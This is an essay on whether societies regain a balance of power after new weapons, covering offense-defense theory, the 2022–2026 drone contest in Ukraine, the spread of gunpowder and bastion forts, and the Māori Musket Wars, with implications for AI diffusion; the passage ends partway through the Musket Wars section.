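# Whether societies return to equilibrium after new military technologies, and whether they will with AI

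## What counts as a return to equilibrium, and what can bring one about?

Historians and political scientists have long studied how new weapons change the balance of power, meaning a distribution of power in which no single state can dominate the others. In the usual account, one side gains an advantage from a new weapon, such as cannon or atomic bombs. Its rivals then copy the weapon, find a defense against it, or threaten a retaliation that makes it too dangerous to use, and something like the old balance returns. People now apply this account to artificial intelligence (AI), a dual-use technology, meaning one with both civilian and military, or both helpful and harmful, uses. If the account is right, societies can expect to adapt to AI roughly as they adapted to earlier weapons, but if it is wrong, or right only after decades of damage, they have more reason to prepare or to slow down.

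Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) at the AI developer Anthropic predict in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that software security will reach a new equilibrium in which AI helps defenders more than attackers. Goldstein, however, thinks it unclear in *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI* whether defenders will protect vulnerable systems in time. The blogger Tabarrok (2023) argues more broadly in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* that AI is unlikely to upset the balance between attack and defense. But the computer engineer Wei Dai replied to him that a person who wants to destroy the world with an engineered pathogen breaks the pattern, because they have nothing to defend.

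The two camps are closer than they look on the transition. Carlini and colleagues themselves warn that it may be tumultuous. A reader of Tabarrok's essay who posts as johnburidan grants that an equilibrium exists in the long run, but asks how long it takes to arrive, which equilibrium it is, and what mischief happens in the meantime. We can't answer these questions until we define "equilibrium", which people use to mean at least four different things.

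### Four meanings of equilibrium

*Parity* means that rivals hold comparable capabilities. A *stable cost ratio* means that the cost of a successful attack, divided by the cost of stopping it, is about the same as before the new technology. A *stable level of harm* means that deaths, thefts or assassinations stay within their old range. *Survival* means that the states or groups that predate the weapon still exist after it arrives.

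The same case can pass one of these tests and fail another. *A theory of equilibrium in the offense defense balance* (Tabarrok, 2024) gives the example of protecting American presidents. In the 19th century, guns were inaccurate at long range, so an assassin had to get close. Accurate rifles removed that obstacle, and the Secret Service responded by buying an armored limousine and putting presidents behind glass. In Tabarrok's account, the level of harm stayed roughly stable, though someone who had projected the trend forward while holding everything else fixed would have predicted that many more presidents would be killed. The cost ratio changed, however, because protecting a president now takes far more equipment than it once did, while a rifle is still cheap.

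Conversely, the cost ratio could stay constant, at a level that looks balanced, while harm stays at its highest. Bressler, Trager and Dafoe (2021), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, modeled two states that choose how heavily to arm and then decide whether to attack. The states do best when defense has a large advantage, because a small army is then enough to keep the peace. When attack has a large advantage, war is likely, but it tends to be short and to do comparatively little damage. The worst outcomes lie in between, where both states arm heavily to deter each other and the wars that do break out are longer and more destructive.

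Whether a society survives is also a separate question from how much harm it suffers. In *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*, O'Keefe objects that war deaths do not measure the balance between attack and defense, and suggests looking at territory and the number of states. A conqueror who wins quickly may kill few people and still end a state. The answer also depends on whose survival one counts. A commenter on Tabarrok's second essay notes that fox and rabbit numbers rise and fall for centuries across a large landscape without either species dying out. According to another comment, local extinctions are common when plants and insects are sealed in a jar. A landscape can therefore be stable as a whole even if foxes wipe out the rabbits in one valley.

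Much of the disagreement about AI comes from people applying different tests. Tabarrok relies heavily on war deaths per head since 1400, which is evidence about harm. Carlini and colleagues forecast something close to the cost ratio, in one field, after an unspecified delay. Those who worry about engineered pathogens are mostly concerned with survival, so all three views could well be right.

### The offense-defense balance

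The cost ratio has the most developed theory behind it. Robert Jervis, in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), asked whether it is easier to take territory or to defend it. He also asked whether anyone can tell forces meant for attack from forces meant for defense. He predicted that as attack gets easier, arms races intensify and war becomes more likely. Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and Can We Measure It?* (1998), defined the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the defender's forces. At 3:1, the attacker must spend three dollars for every dollar the defender spends, which favors defense. A ratio below one favors attack.

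Two rivals have two such ratios, one for each direction of attack, and the combination can be surprising. The newsletter The Course Correct works through a case with invented countries. Countryland lies on open plains and Nationplace in the mountains. If Countryland tries to seize half of Nationplace, the ratio is 3:1, because mountains are easy to hold. If Nationplace tries to seize half of Countryland, the ratio is 1:6, because plains are exposed and Nationplace has built its army for attack. Multiplying the two gives what Glaser and Kaufmann's followers call the compound balance:

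3/1 × 1/6 = 1/2

The result is below one, so it favors attack for both countries, and a dollar spent on attack goes twice as far as a dollar spent on defense. Countryland must spend 3 dollars to overcome each dollar of Nationplace's defense, but 6 dollars to hold off each dollar of Nationplace's attack. Nationplace can spend less than Countryland both when attacking and when defending. It needs only a sixth of a dollar to overcome each dollar of Countryland's defense, and a third of a dollar to hold off each dollar of Countryland's attack.

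Whatever the numbers, if attack is cheaper than defense for one country, it is cheaper for the other too. If the first country must spend *a* dollars on attack for each dollar the second spends on defense, and the second must spend *b* dollars on attack for each dollar the first spends on defense, then for each dollar the other spends, the first pays *a* to attack and 1/*b* to defend, and the second pays *b* to attack and 1/*a* to defend. For both countries, attack is cheaper when *ab* is less than 1. Whether either country does attack depends on much besides *ab*, such as what each expects the other to do.

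Even with the same armies and weapons, the ratio also depends on what the attacker wants and whom it attacks. If Countryland decides to take all of Nationplace instead of half, Nationplace must spread its few people thinly, and the ratio falls from 3:1 to 1:1. If Countryland instead attacked Stateground, an exposed coastal state, the attack would cost half as much as the defense, a ratio of 1:2.

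This is why calling a technology "offensive" or "defensive" makes little sense without saying who is using it against whom, and for what. The Course Correct gives walls as an example. Countryland fortifies its borders and raises Nationplace's ratio from 1:6 to 1:1, so the compound balance between them rises to 3:1 and both now do better by defending. But Stateground has a secret stock of biological weapons, which it has never used for fear that the disease would spread back to its own people. The walls remove that fear. If the compound balance between Countryland and Stateground drops to 1:50, the geometric mean across the two conflicts is √(3 × 0.02), or roughly 1:4, and the balance across the region has shifted toward attack. The newsletter admits that nobody knows whether a geometric mean is the right way to combine conflicts. The story is also contrived, but one such case is enough to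 show that a defensive technology can leave its owner less safe.

In real wars, the effect of new weapons also depends on the opponent. Hammes (2021), in *The Tactical Defense Becomes Dominant Again*, argues that sensors, missiles and drones are shifting land warfare toward the defender, but notes that Azerbaijan attacked Armenia successfully with modern weapons because the Armenians still relied on 20th-century weapons and concepts. *Swords and Shields*, an essay on autonomous weapons, likewise finds that the effect of autonomy depends on where a military applies it and how reliably it works.

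### Five routes back to balance

A side that has fallen behind can recover by copying the weapon, countering it, deterring its use, finding allies, or agreeing with its rival on limits. Each of these can fail, for different reasons.

Copying is the most familiar way to return to equilibrium. It is one form of diffusion, the spread of a technology from its first holder to others by copying, trade, theft or independent invention. The copier has to survive long enough to finish and has to know roughly how the weapon works. It also needs materials, skilled people and institutions, and getting these tends to be slow. Hammes points out that cannon alone did not end the dominance of the castle, because a ruler also needed an economy able to make them and a government able to pay for their upkeep. Even a rich country that can see exactly what it wants may take years. An early 2026 article for the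 Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) reports that the US Army is only now buying its first heavy bomber drones, a type that Ukrainians developed in the spring of 2022.

A countermeasure is a device, tactic or institution that reduces the effect of a weapon without copying it. Tabarrok's second essay contains the best argument for expecting one to appear. If $10,000 worth of drones could destroy a $10 billion aircraft carrier, a navy would buy any defense that worked and cost less than the ships it protected, so it would not necessarily lose all its carriers. The more valuable the target, the more its owner can afford to spend protecting it. The threatened loss is therefore an upper limit on what the new weapon costs the defender, and the real cost is usually much lower.

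The argument is sound, but it assumes that a working defense can be built. A navy may be willing to spend $9 billion on something that nobody knows how to build. One commenter objects that Tabarrok takes for granted that countering a weapon stays cheap relative to the weapon. Another accepts the argument if the defender has spare resources and the means to use them, and if the balance shifts slowly compared with the speed at which defenders adapt. If it shifts fast, one side may win. He compares this to generative adversarial networks, pairs of AI models that engineers train against each other. The contest continues while the two models improve at similar rates, but once one gets too far ahead, the other does not recover. A reader of Tabarrok's first essay observes that speed can hurt a defender even when both sides speed up equally, if some part of the defense takes a fixed amount of time.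 A repair that takes a week is a minor problem against an attacker who needs a year to prepare, but a serious one against an attacker who needs a day.

A defender can deter an attack, without matching the weapon or blocking it, by making the attacker expect unacceptable retaliation, as nuclear powers do. The defender must be able to strike back after being hit and must know who attacked, and the attacker must have something to lose. In Wei Dai's example of a lone killer with a pathogen, at least the last condition fails.

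Alliances can be quicker than anything else on the list, since the ally's weapons already exist. The Course Correct suggests that Countryland's cheapest protection against Stateground's pathogens may be a treaty of friendship with Stateground. An alliance needs a third party that the stronger side has not yet defeated or bought off, that cares about the outcome, and that acts in time. The weaker side then depends on its allies' stocks of weapons and their willingness to keep helping.

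Agreed restraint means rivals promise not to build a weapon, or not to use it. Each must prefer mutual limits to a race it might win, and each must be able to check that the other is keeping its word. Jervis's question about telling offensive from defensive forces matters a great deal here. Inspectors can count missile silos, but they have a much harder time checking a dual-use technology, where the same laboratory or computer serves civilian and military purposes.

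All five take time and require somebody to know that the threat exists. Copying, countermeasures and deterrence also require a defender who survives the weapon's first use.

### Drones in Ukraine, 2022 to 2026

The war that followed Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 is an unusually well-dated example of new weapons prompting countermeasures, which in turn prompt new weapons. Much of this exchange has involved first-person-view (FPV) drones, which are small, cheap aircraft that a pilot steers using video from an onboard camera. The Australian Army Research Centre estimates that seven Ukrainian companies were making about 5,000 drones a year in 2022. By 2025, more than 500 companies were making 4.5 million FPV drones a year.

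At first these drones depended on a radio link, and larger attack drones navigated by satellite. Both kinds of signal can be jammed, and jamming became the main countermeasure. Russian and Ukrainian forces began to expand it significantly in late 2022, less than a year into the war, according to a Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) analysis cited by ThePrint. Together with guns, cages and netting, Ukrainian jamming blunted Russia's drone force, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Russia built a jam-proof drone force*.

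Russia responded to jamming with drones controlled through a fiber-optic cable instead of by radio, which leaves no radio signal to jam. Atlantic Council's *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine* dates the first use of these drones at scale to August 2024, when Ukrainian troops crossed into Russia's Kursk region and had to supply themselves along a single road. Russian crews attacked trucks on that road for seven months. Ukraine lost 25 percent more vehicles than Russia in the Kursk fighting and withdrew in March 2025.

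Ukraine then copied the weapon. By mid-2025 the contest was no longer one-sided, and within months the authorities had approved more than 80 Ukrainian fiber-optic designs. Vivdych (2026) reports in *20% to 70%* that fiber-optic models now make up 70% of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. The copying depended on materials as well as skill. In August 2025 China shipped 328,000 miles of optical fiber to Russia but only 72 miles to Ukraine, according to Washington Post figures cited by Euromaidan Press.

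Having the same drone does not stop the other side's drones, so Ukraine has turned to physical obstacles. It hangs nets over roads near the front and aims to cover up to 4,000 kilometers by the end of 2026, according to Pravda's *Kyjev odpovedá na ruský teror unikátnou kupolou*, a Slovak news report. By mid-October it had covered more than 1,000 kilometers, according to Mukhina (2026), *Ukraine makes its anti-drone road nets a national standard*. Russian crews have already adjusted by sending drones in pairs, so that one tears a hole in the net and the other flies through it, according to *Они очень маленькие*, from the Ukrainian broadcaster 24 Канал. Other defenses are newer. Forsal.pl's *Ukraina wdraża wieżyczkę AI do zestrzeliwania dronów na włóknie optycznym* describes a gun turret that finds and tracks drones by itself but leaves a soldier to authorize the shot. Chapple's *'Smart Barbed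 Wire'* reported on October 1, 2026 that Ukraine was using a fence-like device that snags and cuts the drones' cables. The drones' range has grown to as much as 50 kilometers, and the Institute for the Study of War's *Russia’s Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* records that in early 2026 fiber-optic drones were lying on the ground beside supply roads, waiting for a vehicle.

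Russia gained a much briefer advantage in October 2025, when its armored vehicles began to advance under thick fog that the ordinary cameras on most Ukrainian drones could not see through. Ukraine fitted thermal cameras, which detect heat, to a large share of its drones. Russian gains peaked at about 27 square miles a day on December 1 and 2 and fell to four by the end of the year, according to the CEPA article.

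| Advantage | Began | Ended | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio-controlled drones before large-scale jamming | February 2022 | Late 2022 | Under a year |
| Jamming before large-scale fiber-optic control | Late 2022 | August 2024 | 20 months |
| Russia's lead in fiber-optic drones | August 2024 | Mid-2025 | 10 months |
| Fiber-optic drones without a reliable defense against them | August 2024 | Still open in October 2026 | 26 months so far |
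| Russian vehicles under cover of fog | October 2025 | Early December 2025 | 2 months |

The dates and lengths are rough, but they suggest a slower pace than the figure people usually quote about this war. Samuel Bendett, an analyst cited by CEPA, estimated in the summer of 2025 that the two sides were developing new drones and defenses on a cycle of two weeks to three months. That seems right for a new radio frequency or camera, but replacing the whole method of control took much longer, and a dependable defense against the replacement has taken longer still.

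Defense against long-range attack drones has followed the same pattern. Breaking Defense's *How Ukraine tries to intercept Russian drones more effectively* (2026) summarizes a RUSI study which found that cheap, dispersed short-range air defenses now stop most of Russia's Geran drones, the Russian version of an Iranian design. F-16 and Mirage fighters supplied by Ukraine's allies have shot down well over 2,500 more Geran and Gerbera drones. But Russia makes more than 6,000 one-way attack drones a month, and the fighters cannot keep flying so many hours. By July 2026 Russia was also sending more jet-powered versions, which are too fast for the cheap interceptor drones Ukraine had used against earlier models.

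The drone war has returned to equilibrium in the type of weapon each side holds, within about a year of each major change, but the cost ratio has never settled. Both states have survived, though Ukraine lost its foothold in Kursk before copying the new weapons could help. Conditions also favored recovery, because neither side could defeat the other in a single round, both could watch the enemy's new weapon at work, and both had foreign suppliers. Armies elsewhere now have to start this process from the beginning. Hezbollah has used similar drones against Israeli soldiers in southern Lebanon, Forsal.pl reports, and Israel calls them the most serious threat its forces face there.

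### Frontier and open-weight models

With AI, copying depends heavily on who can get hold of a model. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable AI models at a given date. Its developer usually keeps the trained parameters, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, on its own computers, and so can choose who uses it. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview model first to a group of companies that included Apple, Google and Microsoft, so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar (Anthropic 2026). An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, so its developer cannot take it back. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, uses the term *adaptation buffer* for the time between when a dangerous capability first appears in a frontier model and when it becomes widely available. The buffer may be short.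 According to Schneier on Security's *Mythos Sets the World on Edge*, the security company Aisle reproduced many of Anthropic's published Mythos examples with smaller, cheaper, public models.

AI also has much broader uses than a drone. In a paper on international security, OpenAI argues that general-purpose technologies and long-run changes in economic strength have often shifted the balance of power more than particular weapons have. A lead of that kind would show up in factories, laboratories and tax revenue as well as on the battlefield, and a rival could not counter it with a simple defense like the nets used against drones.

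## What happened as gunpowder weapons spread?

One side could stay ahead in gunpowder weapons for decades, whereas an advantage in drones has usually lasted months in Ukraine. Gunpowder weapons also took centuries to spread across Eurasia. After cannon brought down castle walls, engineers invented forts that could resist cannon fire, and people often cite this to show that defenders catch up. But this example is mainly about European fortresses, and many of the states that fought with gunpowder weapons did not last.

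### From China to Europe

A Chinese alchemical text of 808 contains the first confirmed recipe for something like gunpowder, and a military manual of 1044 has the oldest surviving formula. The early mixture contained too little saltpeter to explode, so Song dynasty armies used it mostly to set things on fire. In 1083 the court sent 250,000 gunpowder arrows to a single garrison. Bombs followed, and then the fire lance, a tube of powder fixed to a spear, which Song troops used at the siege of De'an in 1132. True guns, in which the powder drives a projectile out of a barrel, appeared in the 13th century. The oldest gun with a certain date has an inscription from 1298.

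The Song government tried to keep the technology from its neighbors. In 1073 it banned the sale of sulfur and saltpeter across its border with the Liao, a rival dynasty to the north. But the ban could not stop rivals from capturing Song craftsmen. When the Jin dynasty, which had overthrown the Liao, besieged the Song capital of Kaifeng in 1126, the defenders threw bombs at its troops, and the Jin withdrew with a ransom. They returned several months later with bombs made by captured Song craftsmen and took the city. By 1221 the Jin were attacking a Song city with iron-cased bombs more powerful than anything in its arsenal. Matching each other's weapons did not save either dynasty from the Mongols, who had also adopted gunpowder weapons and finished conquering the Jin in 1234 and the Song in 1279.

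The technology spread much more slowly over longer distances. Recipes first appear in Arabic between 1240 and 1280, and in Europe in 1267, more than two centuries after the Chinese manual. Mongol armies may have carried the knowledge west, but the evidence is thin. The evidence that the knowledge came from China is stronger. Arabic writers called saltpeter "Chinese snow", and early European recipes include arsenic, which does nothing useful in gunpowder but also appears in the Chinese recipes.

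Guns spread faster than gunpowder had. An English manuscript from 1326 shows a gun, and Florence ordered metal cannon the same year, only a few decades after the earliest firmly dated Chinese guns. Korea began making gunpowder in the 1370s, after a scholar bribed a Chinese merchant for the formula. In Japan, firearms mattered little until Portuguese traders brought matchlock guns in 1543.

### How cannon learned to break walls

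For their first hundred years in Europe, cannon did very little damage to castles. Rogers (1993), in *The Military Revolutions of the Hundred Years' War*, follows them through dozens of sieges in the wars between England and France. Early guns spread because they were cheap and frightening. In 1353 a small one cost 13 shillings and 4 pence, a fifth of the price of a springald, an older siege engine. When the English besieged Berwick in 1333, their guns knocked down houses and churches, but the town held out until its food ran out. In the 1410s strong towns were still holding out for about six months, and chroniclers say they surrendered because of hunger rather than gunfire.

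Between 1400 and 1430, guns improved in several ways that reinforced each other. Gunsmiths learned to build long barrels out of iron staves bound with hoops, like a wooden cask. In a longer barrel, the gas pushes the ball over a greater distance, so the ball leaves faster. Because energy rises with the square of speed, a ball that flies 40 percent faster carries about twice the energy. Long barrels also removed the need to seal each shot with wet mud and wait for it to dry. That procedure had been so slow that one gunner who fired three times in a day was suspected of being in league with the devil and had to make a pilgrimage to Rome.

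Powder makers, meanwhile, began mixing their ingredients wet and drying them into grains. Flame spreads quickly through the gaps between grains, and some gunners thought the new powder was three times as strong as the old. Iron smelters found that adding limestone let them get more iron from the same ore. This and the gunsmiths' growing skill cut the price of cannon by about a third.

By the late 1440s French artillery could batter down almost any fortification. Harfleur had resisted an English siege for more than three months in 1440, but it surrendered to French guns after 17 days in 1449. A contemporary English document lists a hundred strongpoints that fell to the French in 1450. By the end of 1453 England had lost everything it held in France except Calais.

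In the same year, the Ottoman sultan Mehmed II used heavy guns to take Constantinople after a 53-day siege. The city's land walls had kept out besiegers for a thousand years. One giant gun was cast by a founder named Orban. According to Byzantine chroniclers, he had first offered his services to the Byzantine emperor, who could not afford him. In 1494 Charles VIII of France took a modern siege train over the Alps into Italy, and he reached Naples by the following February.

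### The bastion fort

Cannon could easily hit and destroy high stone walls, because stone shatters when a ball strikes it squarely and a wall's height helps to bring it down. Italian engineers therefore made walls low and thick, packed them with earth to absorb the blows, and sank them in a wide ditch. In front of the ditch they piled a long, gentle slope of earth, called a glacis, so that attacking gunners could hardly see the wall.

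Low walls are easier to climb, so the engineers also had to change the towers. A round tower always leaves a patch of ground at its foot that no defender can hit. Engineers replaced these towers with bastions, arrowhead-shaped platforms that jut out from the wall. Guns in the side of one bastion could fire straight along the face of the next, so anyone who reached the ditch came under fire from the side.

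Early defences against cannon were improvised. In 1500, when French guns were crumbling the medieval wall of Pisa, the Pisans piled earth behind it and found that the earth withstood cannon better than the stone. In 1509, Padua cut down its old wall and dug a broad ditch with low gun positions projecting into it. The besiegers withdrew after several bloody assaults. Parker (2022), in *Is The Military Revolution Dead Yet?*, dates the first guns that could smash down walls to the 1430s and the first fortresses that could withstand them to the 1520s.

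That is a gap of about 90 years. An Italian might have counted 30 years from the French invasion, or six if counting only to Pisa's bank of earth. The countermeasure came far too late for the English garrisons in Normandy.

It was also expensive. Amsterdam paid 11 million florins for 22 bastions. Attacking was expensive too, because an army now had to surround a fort, starve it, and hold off any relief army. According to the University of Oregon's *Was there a Military Revolution in Sixteenth- and Seventeenth-Century*, the siege of 's-Hertogenbosch in 1629 took 25,000 men and a ring of siege works 40 kilometers long. King Gustavus Adolphus of Sweden commanded 183,000 men in the early 1630s. Of these, 62,000 were in garrisons in Germany, 66,000 were conducting sieges there, and 34,000 stayed home to defend Sweden and Finland, which left only about 20,000 for his main army. *The Military Revolution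 from a Medieval Perspective* points out that wars came to consist of long sieges and often decided nothing.

Forts mostly delayed attackers, which helped defenders more when they had allies who could send help. On Malta in 1565, Fort Saint Elmo held out against the Ottomans for over a month before it fell, which gave a relief force time to arrive from Sicily. Rhodes had partly modernized defenses when the Ottomans attacked in 1522. It resisted for months, but no help could reach it, and it surrendered.

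Attackers eventually learned to defeat the bastion as well. The French engineer Vauban dug three trenches parallel to the walls, each closer than the last, so that his guns and men could advance under cover. At Ath in 1697 he placed guns in the nearest trench and bounced their shot along the top of the ramparts, where it wrecked the defenders' cannon. He had 40,000 soldiers and 20,000 laborers against a garrison of 3,850, and took the town in two weeks with about 200 casualties.

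| Siege | Date | Length | What decided it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rouen | 1418–19 | Nearly 6 months | Hunger |
| Guise | 1424–25 | About 13 months | Lack of supplies |
| Harfleur | 1449 | 17 days | Bombardment |
| Blaye | 1451 | 5 days | Bombardment |
| Constantinople | 1453 | 53 days | Bombardment and assault |
| Padua | 1509 | Besiegers withdrew | Low ramparts and a defended ditch |
| Ostend | 1601–04 | Over 3 years | Slow advance against bastions |
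| Ath | 1697 | 2 weeks | Vauban's trenches and guns |

### The states that did not come back

By 1442 the French government was spending more than twice as much on artillery as on arrows, lances, bows and other traditional equipment. A large kingdom could afford this, but its nobles and smaller neighbors generally could not. Rogers takes this as support for an argument, already familiar to Adam Smith and David Hume, that gunpowder changed Europe's political structure by favoring central governments. Nobles who could once defy the king from behind strong walls now had to give in or pay for a new kind of fort.

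Paying for modern defenses could be just as dangerous. The republic of Siena bankrupted itself on them in the mid-16th century, surrendered in 1555, and soon became a possession of the duke of Florence. Adopting gunpowder weapons early did not guarantee safety either. The dukes of Burgundy had some of the best artillery in Europe in the 1430s, but the last duke died in battle in 1477, and France and the Habsburgs divided his lands.

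The sociologist Charles Tilly estimated that Europe had about 500 roughly independent political units in 1500 and about 25 in 1900. Cannon cannot explain all of that decline. Hundreds of small German states survived the age of the bastion fort and disappeared only in Napoleon's time and after. The new forts also protected some small, rich states, such as the Dutch Republic, against much larger enemies. It seems that gunpowder raised the minimum a state had to spend to stay independent, and that the bastion fort restored strong defenses without lowering that minimum.

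### Was there a military revolution?

Historians have argued since 1955 about how much of this amounts to a single "military revolution". Michael Roberts, who introduced the idea in a lecture that year, placed it between 1560 and 1660. In his account, drilled infantry with muskets replaced men with lances and pikes, armies grew as much as tenfold, and the larger armies changed strategy and then government. Geoffrey Parker moved the emphasis to fortresses. He argued that bastion forts turned wars into long sieges, that sieges required bigger armies, and that states had to grow to pay for them. He also argued that these innovations helped Europeans gain control of over a third of the world's land by 1775.

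The historian John Lynn and others have heavily criticized the link between forts and large armies. A king with more subjects and better tax collectors could have raised a bigger army whatever forts his enemies built. Before writing his best-known book, Parker (1976) conceded part of this in *The "Military Revolution," 1560–1660*, which says that the growth of armies also depended on factors unrelated to the art of war.

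The other main difficulty is dating, since a change that takes three centuries seems too slow to call a revolution. Rogers proposes several shorter revolutions: infantry in the 14th century, artillery in the 15th, then fortification, then military administration. He borrows a model from biology, punctuated equilibrium, in which long periods of stability alternate with bursts of rapid change. In his view, each military revolution was an attempt to reverse an imbalance that the previous one had created. Parker now accepts this model. If Rogers is right, balance does return, but its return also sets off the next upheaval.

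Parker's best example of copying is the musket volley. Muskets were slow to load, so in 1594 the Dutch commander Willem Lodewijk of Nassau proposed that the front rank fire together and march to the back to reload while the next rank fired. The Swedish king Gustavus Adolphus won the battle of Breitenfeld with volleys in September 1631. Sweden's lead ended fourteen months later at Lützen, when his Catholic enemies used the same technique against him. He died in the battle, along with some 6,000 others.

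Armies outside Europe also developed volley fire. An Ottoman chronicler described musketeers firing by ranks in 1595, and a Chinese manual of the 1630s illustrates the same drill. Critics, among them the historian Scott Taylor, accuse Parker of underrating these armies. Parker replies that only the Dutch version led to the killing at Lützen. This is a reasonable defense of his claim about where European volley fire came from, but it does little to support his larger claim about why Europe pulled ahead. If the Ottomans and Chinese also had volley fire, something else must explain Europe's lead.

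### Why Europe pulled ahead

Andrade (2017) points out in *The gunpowder age* that the Chinese began using gunpowder in war four centuries before the West had it, yet Britain easily beat China in the Opium War of 1839–42. Andrade argues that China lost because it had fallen out of practice during a long peace under the Qing dynasty, from 1760 to 1839, while European states kept fighting one another and improving their weapons. Sempa (2016), in a review also titled *The Gunpowder Age*, presents the book as a challenge to Victor Davis Hanson and Niall Ferguson, who attribute Western dominance to Western culture.

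The economic historian Philip Hoffman thinks competition is too vague an answer, because rulers in Asia and the Middle East competed as well. Hoffman, in *Why Was It Europeans Who Conquered the World?*, argues that what mattered was the form it took in western Europe, which was a winner-take-all tournament. The logic of such a tournament fits in a few lines. Two rulers want a prize worth *P*. To compete at all, each must pay a fixed cost *b* to set up an army and the taxes to support it. The first then buys military effort at a price of *c*₁ per unit and the second at *c*₂, and each ruler's chance of winning equals his share of the total effort. If both compete, and each chooses his best reply to the other, then

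total effort = *P* / (*c*₁ + *c*₂)

and the first ruler's expected gain is

*P* × (*c*₂ / (*c*₁ + *c*₂))² − *b*

Suppose two rulers compete for a prize worth 100, and each faces a fixed cost of 10 plus 1 per unit of effort. Together they buy 50 units, and each can expect to gain 25 − 10 = 15, so both take part. If the second ruler's cost per unit rises to 3, perhaps because his subjects resist taxation, his expected gain falls to 6.25 − 10 = −3.75, so he stays out. The first ruler then has no opponent and needs only a token army. If armies improve their guns mainly by using them, progress will be fast where rivals are well matched and the prize is large, and it will nearly stop where one ruler has no serious challenger.

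That describes China fairly well. The EH.net review of Hoffman's book *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* highlights his evidence that Chinese rulers collected little tax, spent heavily on defense against nomads at the expense of their navy, and invested in gunpowder weapons only intermittently. Andrade and Hoffman agree that a long peace would slow the improvement of guns. Their explanations diverge on India, where wars were frequent in the 18th century and armies still fell behind, so peace alone can't be the reason. Hoffman's model can explain this, since a ruler who finds it hard to raise money will spend little on war however often he fights. But the prize and the costs in the model are hard to measure, which makes it easy to fit the model to a known result.

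### When one ruler held most of the guns

In several Asian states, by contrast, a single power became dominant. Historians call the Ottoman, Safavid and Mughal states "gunpowder empires", on the theory that a ruler who owned nearly all the siege guns could defeat any provincial lord who retreated to a fortress. The monopoly was never complete. Kingdoms in southern India, for example, were hiring gunners from Turkey and the Arab countries before the Mughals arrived. The monopoly also didn't extend beyond each empire's borders. After Ottoman guns beat the Safavid cavalry at Chaldiran in 1514, the Safavids built up their own firearms, and the two empires fought on and off until they settled their border in 1639.

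Japan went furthest toward rule by a single power. Its warlords quickly copied the Portuguese matchlock after 1543 and used it against each other for decades, much as European rulers did. These wars ended after the Tokugawa family took control in the early 1600s. In 1615 it destroyed its last major rival at Osaka and limited each lord to one castle. More than two centuries of nearly unbroken internal peace followed. Losing the balance of power was probably an improvement for most people in Japan, at least until foreign warships with much better guns arrived in the 1850s.

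Rulers sometimes chose not to spread a weapon among their own people for similar reasons. Rogers tells how Charles VI of France gave up the idea of making all his subjects train with the bow, although English archers had repeatedly beaten his family's armies. The training would have helped France against England, but he realized that the common archers, if they gathered together, would be stronger than the princes and nobles who ran France.

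### Which kinds of equilibrium returned

Parity returned most reliably, but only among states that were already large or rich. European powers copied siege guns and bastion forts within decades, and Sweden's enemies were using volley fire against it 14 months after the Battle of Breitenfeld. The early lead passed between Europe and China, and by 1839 Europe was further ahead than China had ever been.

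The cost ratio kept shifting. Defenders had the advantage in sieges until about the 1420s, attackers until the 1520s, and defenders again until Vauban's methods spread in the late 17th century. Each period lasted longer than most people's lives, so someone born in Normandy in 1400 or Milan in 1480 would have had little reason to expect a stable balance.

The harm gunpowder did is harder to judge. Three of about 900 knights died at Brémule in 1119, while 6,000 of roughly 40,000 men died at Lützen in 1632. But Rogers attributes the first great rise in battlefield deaths, which came before cannon mattered much, to pikes and longbows, so gunpowder accounts for only part of the difference.

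Whether a state survived depended heavily on its size. France and the Ottoman Empire lasted through the whole period, while Byzantium, Burgundy and Siena did not. Europe kept a balance of power for centuries after the cannon arrived, but among fewer and larger states, and a small state in 1450 had no good way of knowing whether it would survive.

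## What happened to societies that could not match a new weapon in time?

The Māori of New Zealand went through a cycle similar to Europe's, but in about 30 years instead of 300. They had no guns until European ships began to visit in the late 18th century. One tribe acquired muskets before the others and raided them. The others then bought muskets too, and by the 1830s most tribes had so many that nobody could win easily. These conflicts, the Musket Wars, are one of the clearest examples of a return to balance after a new weapon. They also killed roughly 20,000 people in a population of perhaps 100,000, and some groups never recovered what they lost.

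### The Musket Wars

In New Zealand, muskets did badly at first. Around 1807, some 500 warriors of Ngāpuhi, a tribe from the far north, marched against their neighbors Ngāti Whātua with a handful of guns. According to RNZ's *The Musket Wars*, a Ngāti Whātua chief told his men to drop to the ground when the Ngāpuhi raised their guns. The shots passed over their heads, and his men cut down the Ngāpuhi before they could reload. Hongi Hika, a survivor, came to believe that Ngāpuhi would be unbeatable with enough muskets.

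The Ngāpuhi of New Zealand were well placed to get muskets because they lived around the Bay of Islands, the port that European ships visited most. *Firearms on the fringe of empire* (Hepburn-Roper, 2022) describes their hold on the early gun trade as a near-monopoly. From 1818 they raided across the North Island. Their leader Hongi Hika sailed to England in 1820 and picked up at least 300 muskets in Sydney on his way home. In 1822 he led about 3,000 warriors against Mātakitaki, a fortress where some 5,000 people of the Waikato tribes had taken shelter. The defenders panicked at the gunfire, and up to 1,500 people died that day, many of them in the crush when a bridge collapsed.

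Catching up was expensive. In 1820 one musket cost 200 baskets of potatoes or up to 15 pigs, according to the national encyclopedia, Te Ara, though RNZ puts the top price at 25 pigs. Tribes had to reorganize their economies to grow food and prepare flax for European traders. Captives did much of this work, so each successful raid helped to buy muskets for the next, and Te Papa's *War, migration, and change* describes Ngāpuhi taking more and more people to do it. NZHistory's *Changing cost of muskets 1814-1827* shows that prices peaked between 1818 and the early 1820s, during the great northern raids, so the tribes under attack had to pay the most when they needed muskets most urgently.

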